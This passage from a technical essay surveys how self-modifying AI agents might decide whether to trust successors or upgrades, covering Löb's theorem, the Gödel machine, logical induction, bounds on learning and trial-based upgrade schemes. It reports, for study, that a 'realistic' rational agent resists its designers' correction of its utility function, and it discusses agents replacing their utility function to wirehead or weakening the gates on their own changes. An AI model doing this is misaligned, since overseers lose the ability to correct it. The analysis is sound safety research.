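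More computing time makes simulation easier, but Löb's theorem still applies. An agent can add an axiom stating that its theory is reliable, but it then reasons in a stronger theory, which it also can't prove reliable.

### Partial ways around the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They found technical ways for an agent to approve a very similar successor, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

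Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism uses a theory with a symbol for a whole number of levels of trust, without fixing the number. Each agent trusts what its successor proves with one level fewer. All generations can use the same axioms, and none can tell that it is the last. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the drawback is that the agent's idea of safety has to be split into separate statements about individual time steps. A more powerful version allows goals such as getting something done eventually, and gives the agent some time before it must choose a deadline. In another construction, the consistency waterfall, an agent trusts its own conclusions only for goals of the form "this check comes out right at every step", which includes "never cut the power" but not "press the button some day".

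These limits may be partly a good thing. Suppose an agent must ensure that a button eventually gets pressed, and each day it can press the button or leave the job to a successor with the same instructions. If it fully trusts the successor, it can prove that the job will get done without it, so it waits. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Logicians at MIRI called this the procrastination paradox.

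### Hibbard's finite universe

Hibbard thinks agents can avoid the difficulty by giving up Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the infinitely many whole numbers. Our universe can hold at most about $10^{120}$ bits, so there are finitely many possible environments, histories and programs. A claim about all of them is then a finite list of separate claims, and a computer could in principle check each one. The resulting theory is consistent and complete, and a program can decide every question in it. Hibbard considers inaccurate models of the world and limits on memory and speed more serious problems.

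Hibbard is right that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the finite theory. But an agent inside the universe can't use the theory safely, because that requires replacing each general claim with a separate claim for every case. A claim about every state of an environment of just 400 bits expands into about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ claims, more than the number of bits in Hibbard's universe. The agent would have to rely on short, general arguments instead, and Löb's theorem applies to those.

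Critch's paper shows that limiting the length of proofs isn't enough to escape. Write $\Box_n\,p$ for "there is a proof of $p$ with at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$. His theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\ T \text{ proves } \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k)$$

The limit $f(k)$ must grow with $k$, but it can grow very slowly. If describing a proof inside the theory lengthens it by at most a constant factor, as Critch expects for real theorem provers, $f(k)$ can be the square of the number of binary digits in $k$. For $k = 2^{100}$, that is about 10,000 characters. An agent that trusted all its proofs within such a limit, for every $k$, would prove $p(k)$ for all large $k$, whether or not $p(k)$ was true.

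Critch's theorem is a strong but incomplete answer to Hibbard. It requires a theory that can describe every computable function, and it concerns a whole family of limits, so it doesn't cover a finite theory with one fixed limit.

If the limit on proof length is fixed at $n$ characters, an agent can justify trusting short proofs of any particular statement $p$ by searching every string of up to $n$ characters for a proof. If it finds one, $p$ is a theorem, so "if there is a short proof of $p$, then $p$ is true" holds. If it finds none, the conditional holds trivially. The search takes a great deal of computation, since an alphabet of 64 symbols gives about $2 \times 10^{90}$ strings of fifty characters.

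AIXItl would face this difficulty if it had to approve a larger AIXItl. The guarantee behind the larger version's highest claim assumes that its proof system proves only true statements, which the smaller version can't prove in general. The smaller version could instead check every possible proof within the larger version's limit, but it would then have to repeat the larger version's enormous set-up. A successor with a lower limit would take less work to check, so the asymmetry of capacity applies here too.

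### When a proof makes itself true

Critch mainly applies the theorem to a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof of up to $k$ characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. For large enough $k$, two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems that each would wait for the other until both searches failed and both defected. None of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked about this case gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first.

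Let $p(k)$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If a short proof of $p(k)$ exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes $p(k)$ true. This implication is the theorem's hypothesis, so the proof exists for large $k$.

The result also holds for different programs with different search limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will and both limits are large enough. A small program therefore doesn't need to simulate a much larger one to trust that it will cooperate. Earlier designs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a single added comment in the other program's code made them defect. An agent that applied the same test to its successors would reject every upgrade, because an upgraded successor is not an exact copy.

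This doesn't carry over to safety, because proving that an action is safe does not make it safe. FairBot's proof can make its conclusion true because the conclusion is about what FairBot will do.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for an agent that demands proof before changing itself is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, lets the agent rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for proofs. It works as follows:

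1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows of the environment, the cost of its actions, and the utility it is to maximize.
2. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs and propose rewrites.
3. The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem about the current proposal:

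$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

4. If $t_1$ hasn't passed yet, the machine waits for it and hands control to the new program.

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it kept its present program, including finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber proves that switching is therefore worth more than waiting for an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. He calls such a change globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the way the machine searches.

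The machine only has to show which utility is larger, not calculate either one. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts with AIXItl as its problem solver. If repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward in its world, a short proof could show that the machine would do better to break off AIXItl's enormous set-up and start pressing.

Finding the proof may take much longer than writing it down. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that halves with every extra bit in the program's length. A 30-bit program that runs for a million steps therefore takes about $10^{15}$ steps to find, or a millisecond at $10^{18}$ steps per second. At the same speed, finding a 100-bit program with the same running time would take about 40 billion years.

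Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove from those axioms. This matters when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the changes they justify are real improvements, and to show that in general, the machine would have to prove that its own theorems are true. Löb's theorem seems to rule this out. A narrower argument might still work, for example if the faster search left more time for the problem solver.

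The machine must also pass up any improvement that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who writes that without a proof "humans cannot do much either." But people buy faster computers based on experience, without a proof that they will be worth the money. A Gödel machine could do the same only if its axioms let it derive a theorem about expected utility from that experience.

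### Logical induction

Another approach is to reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent may therefore be able to assign high probability to its successor being right without proving it.

The most developed theory of this kind is in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. The probabilities are like prices in a market for tickets that each pay a dollar if a particular statement is true. Prices change daily as new theorems come in and the market computes for longer. The market is a logical inductor if no trader who calculates bets efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

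A logical inductor assigns a statement $\phi$ a probability of at least 95%, on the condition that it will rate $\phi$ above 95% on some later day. This holds even if it currently rates $\phi$ as unlikely. The guarantee is approximate and takes hold only as the days go on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that the inductor's current probability for a statement matches the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. If it rates a statement at 30% today, it might assign a 20% chance to rating it at 90% later and an 80% chance to rating it at 15%, which averages 30%.

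An inductor does not defer to its exact later probabilities for paradoxical sentences such as "on that later day, the probability of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so today's inductor, conditioning on that value, assigns the sentence a very low probability instead of 0.5. If it conditions only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5. Its trust therefore extends only to later beliefs specified with limited precision.

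The theorem provides something close to what an agent needs to trust an upgrade that only adds thinking time. Today's inductor can defer to the beliefs it will reach after more computation without knowing what they will be. But the theorem applies only if the procedure stays the same, and it doesn't cover what the successor will use its beliefs for.

Logical inductors are also far too slow to run. If an efficient trader could calculate the prices, it could work out today's price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". It would buy if the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents every time. So calculating the prices must take longer than any fixed power of the number of days, which is the theory's limit on efficient traders. The published algorithm imitates a growing list of traders and searches for prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.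 Trying every combination of prices for just 20 statements, in steps of one cent, would take about $10^{40}$ tries. Using only the early prices would not help, because they can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues point out.

### Trust between successive decisions

Demski and colleagues say that an agent's earlier self trusts its later self if it could modify the later self's decision but doesn't prefer to. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent is never motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time like tiles on a floor.

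Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all situations at once. They easily prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself, but they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do.

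The other version chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to trust itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and won't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press will be red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It would rather press green and rewire itself to press green again, which guarantees $10.

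Under assumptions that rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not which action that rule will produce. The proof's weak point is a further assumption that the agent values its later choice as highly as if it had already worked out the best action. They call this assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

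*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if an agent undervalues its later choice by at most some amount, say 0.05, then no self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by more than that same amount. For the agent to end up trusting itself completely, this error has to shrink to zero as it learns.

These theorems have little bearing on upgrades, however. In the last theorem, a self-modification can only force one action in one situation. The proof also assumes that the agent could do just as well by pretending to modify itself and then taking that action anyway. But an agent that needs more memory to find a good chess move can't find it by pretending to add memory. The assumption also excludes games like HeatingUp, where the box reacts to how much the agent computes.

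Demski and colleagues expect some limits to remain in any realistic theorem about learning agents. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it can't see all the consequences in finite time.

### Modifications that carry their own proofs

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent wants to approve everything its successor may later prove. The agent can avoid the obstacle by keeping a checker that inspects each proof as it arrives. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes this for programs that modify themselves. A person, a search program or a language model suggests a change and supplies a proof that it respects some rule. The checker, a small, trusted program, then accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody has to trust the source, which may be far more capable than the checker.

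Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can modify it from within. Everything that worked before a change must still give the same result afterward. One accepted change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6, so no proof can exist that the change meets the requirement, and the checker rejects it.

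A rule this strict suits changes that add an ability or make the same calculation faster. It would rule out the upgrade from 11-bit to 12-bit programs in the toy example, because that upgrade changes the agent's choice in cycle 4. Such upgrades are made largely to change old decisions. A looser rule, such as one that protects only the way the agent calculates its reward, could allow the upgrade, but then the proof wouldn't show that the new decisions are better.

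If nothing can change the checker, it could also hinder improvement. In Amin's system, a program can modify the rules for accepting changes, but only if another checker one level up approves. This again raises the question of what the top level may prove about those below, and Amin lists the logic of such repeated self-trust as an open problem.

Many useful properties of an agent have no proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead uses a statistical gate, for agents built around a language model that never changes. Each change to the surrounding software, or to a small component that steers the model, needs a certificate that uses up part of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, for example, the gate could allow a 2.5% risk of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and so on, keeping the total within 5% for any number of changes. Gates like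 this can only select among behaviors that the unchanging model already produces, and the guarantee would not cover a successor with a larger model.

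## How errors in the self-model affect the choice to upgrade

Even an agent with good reason to trust its successor may turn down an upgrade, because by its own beliefs there is nothing to gain. A Bayesian agent judges every policy by the same mixture of hypotheses, $\xi$. If $w_\nu$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average if $\nu$ were true, the agent values $\pi$ at

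$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

An agent that plans perfectly follows the policy with the highest value on this measure. A successor with a larger hypothesis class is another policy, so it can't score higher. It can tie if its extra hypotheses never change what it does. In that case, upgrading is a loss if the agent has to give up any reward to do it.

In the noisy toy game, the expected total rewards over all four cycles are:

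| | 11-bit agent plays | 12-bit agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| If program A is true | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| If program B is true | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| Average, with 80% on A and 20% on B | 3.28 | 3.36 |

The 11-bit agent believes only in program A, so it uses the top row and expects a loss of 0.08 from the upgrade. The 12-bit agent uses the bottom row and expects a gain of 0.08 from the same upgrade. Each agent therefore prefers itself to the other, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

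The argument assumes that an upgrade affects rewards only through the agent's later choices. It fails if some hypothesis in the class predicts higher rewards after the purchase, for whatever reason. This is how Hibbard's agent can value an upgrade it doesn't understand.

### Evidence and computation

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects, by its own beliefs, to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. In the toy game without noise, with one cycle left and the weights still at 0.8 and 0.2, going left has an expected reward of 0.8. If the agent could first find out which program is true, it would get 1 for certain, so the information is worth 0.2. The agent can work this out even if it has no doubts about its own reasoning.

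Thinking for longer can't change AIXI's choice, because AIXI has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. An approximate agent that keeps AIXI's formula assumes the same about itself, which is why it saw extra processors as a waste of money in the earlier example. An agent can see value in more computation only if its self-model allows that its current choice might be wrong.

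Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald showed how to calculate the value of further computation. They treated a computation as an action that is worth taking if the expected improvement in the agent's choice outweighs the time it takes. Suppose a chess program estimates that its best move has a 60% chance of winning and another move has 55%. It also estimates that a minute's search has a 25% chance of raising the second figure to 70% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 50%. Only the first result would change its choice, so the search would raise its expected chance of winning by $0.25 \times (0.70 - 0.60) = 0.025$. The program should search if losing a minute on the clock would reduce its chance of winning by less than that amount.

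Any error in the self-model directly affects the calculated value of searching. A program that assumes its estimates are exact sets this value at zero and never searches. One that expects the second estimate to be 70% or 40% with equal probability sets it at 0.05, and would give up twice as much as it should to search.

Good's result also relies on the agent drawing the right conclusions from the evidence, and an agent that stops computing partway through may not do so. In the earlier example, AIXItl's choice got worse when its time limit was raised from short to medium.

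Deciding what to compute also takes computation. Russell and Wefald kept this manageable by valuing one computation at a time, as if the agent would act right after it. This method undervalues computations that are useful only in combination, such as the steps of a search that finds nothing new at 10 or 11 bits and finds program B at 12.

### Mistaking past errors for interference

An agent might want more computation without recognizing that its own reasoning is limited. Wyeth's off-policy variant of AIXI recomputes what it intended to do in the past and treats any recorded action that differs as corruption. An approximate version that has gained processors may mistake its old errors for corruption, since its recomputed actions no longer match the recorded ones. Because the mismatches date from when it had few processors, it may conclude that more processors reduce corruption. Wyeth thinks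 this could happen under some approximation schemes, but he hasn't been able to prove it.

The agent's explanation would be false, since nothing interfered, but it would still be a useful guide. The variant's mathematics allows this explanation because the corruption may depend on everything that has happened so far, including a purchase of processors. The agent also wouldn't be confusing computation with hindsight, because it recomputes its action for cycle 50 using only the percepts it had received by that cycle.

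According to Wyeth, the obstacle to the proof is that the approximations may not converge stably. In the AIXItl example, an agent with the medium time limit would judge the correct decision it made with the short limit to be corrupted. A changed answer for cycle 1 also alters the history from which the agent recomputes cycle 2, so one unstable decision could make a long run of later decisions look corrupted, largely regardless of how good they were.

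Even with stable convergence, the agent might learn only to hold on to what it has. Suppose it has spent 100 cycles at each of three levels of computation and now recomputes all 300 decisions at the highest level:

| Units of computation at the time | Decisions that no longer match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 (present level) | 0 |

The bottom figure is zero however poor the agent's present decisions are, because rerunning the same program for the same time gives the same answers. So the agent has evidence that losing processors would hurt its decisions, but no evidence that adding them would help. It could look for such evidence by using idle time to redo recent decisions with more computation than they originally had. Any new mismatches would suggest that more processors could help.

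### Fully rational agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, if an agent chooses perfectly, whether the ability to rewrite itself does any harm depends on how it values the future. In the paper's model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use in the next cycle.

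One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it earns 0.7 per cycle by playing properly, would earn 0.2 if it stopped caring about chess, and discounts by 0.9 per cycle. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of valuing the change:

| Value function | Judges the future by | Expects future moves from | Value of the change | Value of no change |
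|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the new utility function | either policy | 10 | 7 |
| Ignorant | the current utility function | the current policy | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | the current utility function | the successor's policy | 2 | 7 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes it will keep playing as it does now, so it might make the change by accident. Agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect them, including those that keep AIXI's formula, are typically ignorant in this way. In the processor example, an immediate reward of 0.1 was enough to make an indifferent agent accept a bad sale.

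The realistic agent declines. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is the best possible by the realistic measure, every policy it later adopts will act just as well by the original utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time. The agent gives every possible percept some probability, so a successor that would act worse after even one of them has a lower expected value, and the agent won't choose it. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches.

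This result concerns the safety of self-modification. The successor acts as well as the original but no better, since the original already acts perfectly. Everitt and colleagues note that a modification could still save computing time, but their model leaves this out. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification does, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility depend on the modification. The first assumption fails when an upgrade is valuable because it would discover a planning method the agent doesn't yet know.

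The realistic agent also has drawbacks. It resists its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. It may also stop itself from exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. It would then not run the experiments that might have shown an upgrade to be worthwhile.

### Slightly imperfect agents

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the realistic agent but drops the assumption that it is perfect. The paper considers an agent that either makes slightly worse choices than it could, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs, or discounts the future too steeply.

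Only the flawed choices get more dangerous with time. Suppose the agent's first choice, including its choice of successor, falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$. The expected loss from cycle $t$ onward, compared with having kept the original policy, is then at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most that an agent can earn. The bound grows exponentially because the agent barely counts what happens later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, losing everything from cycle 67 onward means losing 10 at that point, but in cycle 1 the agent values this loss at only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01. An agent that is careless to within 0.01 could therefore accept a change on its first day that later ruins it completely.

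For errors of 0.01 and a maximum of 10, the bounds are as follows:

| Flaw | Cycle 1 | Cycle 23 | Cycle 45 | Cycle 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.01 per cycle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities of percepts wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An agent with wrong beliefs or a wrong utility function still chooses perfectly by its own standard, so it never picks a successor that does worse by that standard. According to Tětek and colleagues, it can lose no more than a similar agent that cannot modify itself. The same is true of an impatient agent, though its loss can be very large from the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it prefers seven cycles of full reward followed by no reward over seven cycles of no reward followed by full reward forever. If the right discount factor is 0.99, that choice loses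 about 86 of a possible 100 units of discounted reward.

The theorem also limits what a nearly perfect agent can gain by modifying itself. Wherever its original policy is still within 0.01 of the best, no successor can beat that policy by more than 0.01, while a bad successor could eventually lose the full 10. Such an agent therefore has a good reason to leave itself alone. That reason is much weaker for a depth-4 chess player, which could gain a great deal because its choices may be far from the best.

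These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every agent would decline like this. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. The decline isn't a problem if only the discounted total matters, since that total never falls by more than $\varepsilon$. But it matters when designers use discounting only to make planning easier and still care about what happens in cycle 67.

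Knowing the size of its own error might not make the agent safer. Tětek and colleagues point out that any deliberation about the error would be subject to the same error. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about it more precisely would be more reluctant to change itself.

### Upgrades that spoil learning

An agent could also choose a successor that looks better on all the evidence so far but can no longer learn reliably from new evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) uses proofs rather than experiments to study this problem for a learner that sees labeled examples and has to label new ones, which is a simpler setting than AIXI's.

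In the main example, the learner separates points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and can modify itself by raising the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 points, even random ones, so its perfect fit to 20 examples is no evidence that it will label the next one correctly. But each increase in degree may improve the fit, so an agent that judges changes by fit may keep raising the degree.

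The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree up to 19, it is 20. Wang and colleagues prove that some fixed number of examples is enough for near-best predictions with high probability, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the union of all the classes the agent might reach has a finite VC dimension.

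Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately isn't enough. A class containing one polynomial has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move between any of these classes can reach every polynomial, and the set of all polynomials has an infinite VC dimension.

Wang and colleagues propose two gates to keep an agent within the limit. Every new class must lie inside a fixed family with a VC dimension of at most $K$, and the new predictor's error on separate validation data must be lower than the old one's by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one. Even if the measured error is too low by $\varepsilon_V$ for the new predictor and too high by $\varepsilon_V$ for the old one, the new predictor's true error is still lower by at least $\tau$.

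The gates can make the agent reject many good changes. Up to a constant factor, $\varepsilon_V$ is $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$ for $n$ validation examples and a failure probability of $\delta$. With a constant of 1, $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.036. If $\tau = 0.01$, the agent must then reject any change that lowers its measured error by less than about 8 percentage points. The guarantee also limits how many changes the agent can accept. If the true error starts at 30% and the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, the limit is 20.

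The theorem relies on the examples being independent draws from a source that never changes. An agent that acts on its world doesn't get such data, because its actions affect what it sees next. The agent must also fix the permitted family before looking at the validation data, and it must not be able to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues admit that this last condition leads to a regress, since whatever protects the gates must itself be protected.

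A Bayesian agent need not avoid a larger hypothesis class because of this result. AIXI's class contains every computable rule and so has an infinite VC dimension, but its prediction method still learns because it doesn't need a single number of examples that is enough whichever rule is true. The prior weight of the true environment limits the method's total prediction error. In the noisy toy game, adding program B raises that limit from 0 to 0.22 if A is true and lowers it from infinity to 1.61 if B is true. A larger class is more dangerous for an approximate agent that drops the preference for short programs and adopts whichever hypothesis fits the data best.

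More speed doesn't harm learning in this framework, but losing memory can. Wang and colleagues give the example of learning a threshold $k$ from whole numbers labeled by whether they are at least $k$. Although this class has a VC dimension of only 1, a machine with 8 bits of lasting memory has 256 states, so it can't distinguish all the possible thresholds however many examples it receives.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human correction. It argues that once an agent has changed itself without limit, a finite amount of feedback may no longer generalize to new situations. If so, engineers might be unable to undo a bad upgrade through training. That worry seems reasonable, but the theorem shows only that correction isn't guaranteed to work, and Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often learn far better than such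 worst-case bounds suggest.

### Testing before committing

An agent with a poor self-model can turn down a good upgrade or accept a harmful one. Suppose it earns 0.5 per cycle and has 100 cycles left. An upgrade has a 60% chance of raising this to 0.6 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.3. The agent can refuse, commit for good, or pay 1 to make a backup, try the upgrade for ten cycles and then decide. If the trial shows for certain which kind of upgrade it is, the changes in total reward are:

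| Option | If the upgrade is good | If it is harmful | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Test, then decide | +9 | −3 | +4.2 |

If the agent can't test the upgrade, it should accept only if it thinks the chance that the upgrade is good is above 67%. If it can, it should run the test when its estimate is between 25% and 94%, and accept without testing above that. The agent's self-model can therefore be quite inaccurate and still lead it to run the test.

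The agent must still give the upgrade some chance of being good. An agent that trusts its own mixture entirely, like the 11-bit agent, gives it none, so it won't run a trial and forgoes the 4.2. An agent that is 95% sure the upgrade is good commits at once and ends up 6.2 worse off, on average, than if it had tested. Refusing is also easier to correct, since the agent can accept the upgrade later and lose only 0.1 for each cycle of delay.

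A real trial would give a less clear result. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a good upgrade sometimes does badly by chance and a harmful one sometimes does well. The best rule is then to keep the upgrade if at least five of the ten rewards are 1. This rule keeps a good upgrade 83% of the time and a harmful one 15% of the time, and the expected gain falls to 2.2.

A short trial doesn't help against the slow decline that Tětek and colleagues describe. If a harmful successor performs like a good one for the first ten cycles and gets worse only afterward, it passes the trial. An agent that commits without a trial then loses 0.8 on average, and one that runs the trial and trusts it loses 1.8, because the trial adds a loss of 1 and never changes the agent's decision. A longer trial would catch a decline that starts in cycle 11, but not one that starts in cycle 67.

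The agent also shouldn't let its successor decide whether to revert. The successor will usually judge the old version to be worse by its own beliefs, as the 12-bit agent does in the toy game. A timer outside the successor's control should restore the backup unless the old version reads a log that the successor couldn't alter and approves the change.
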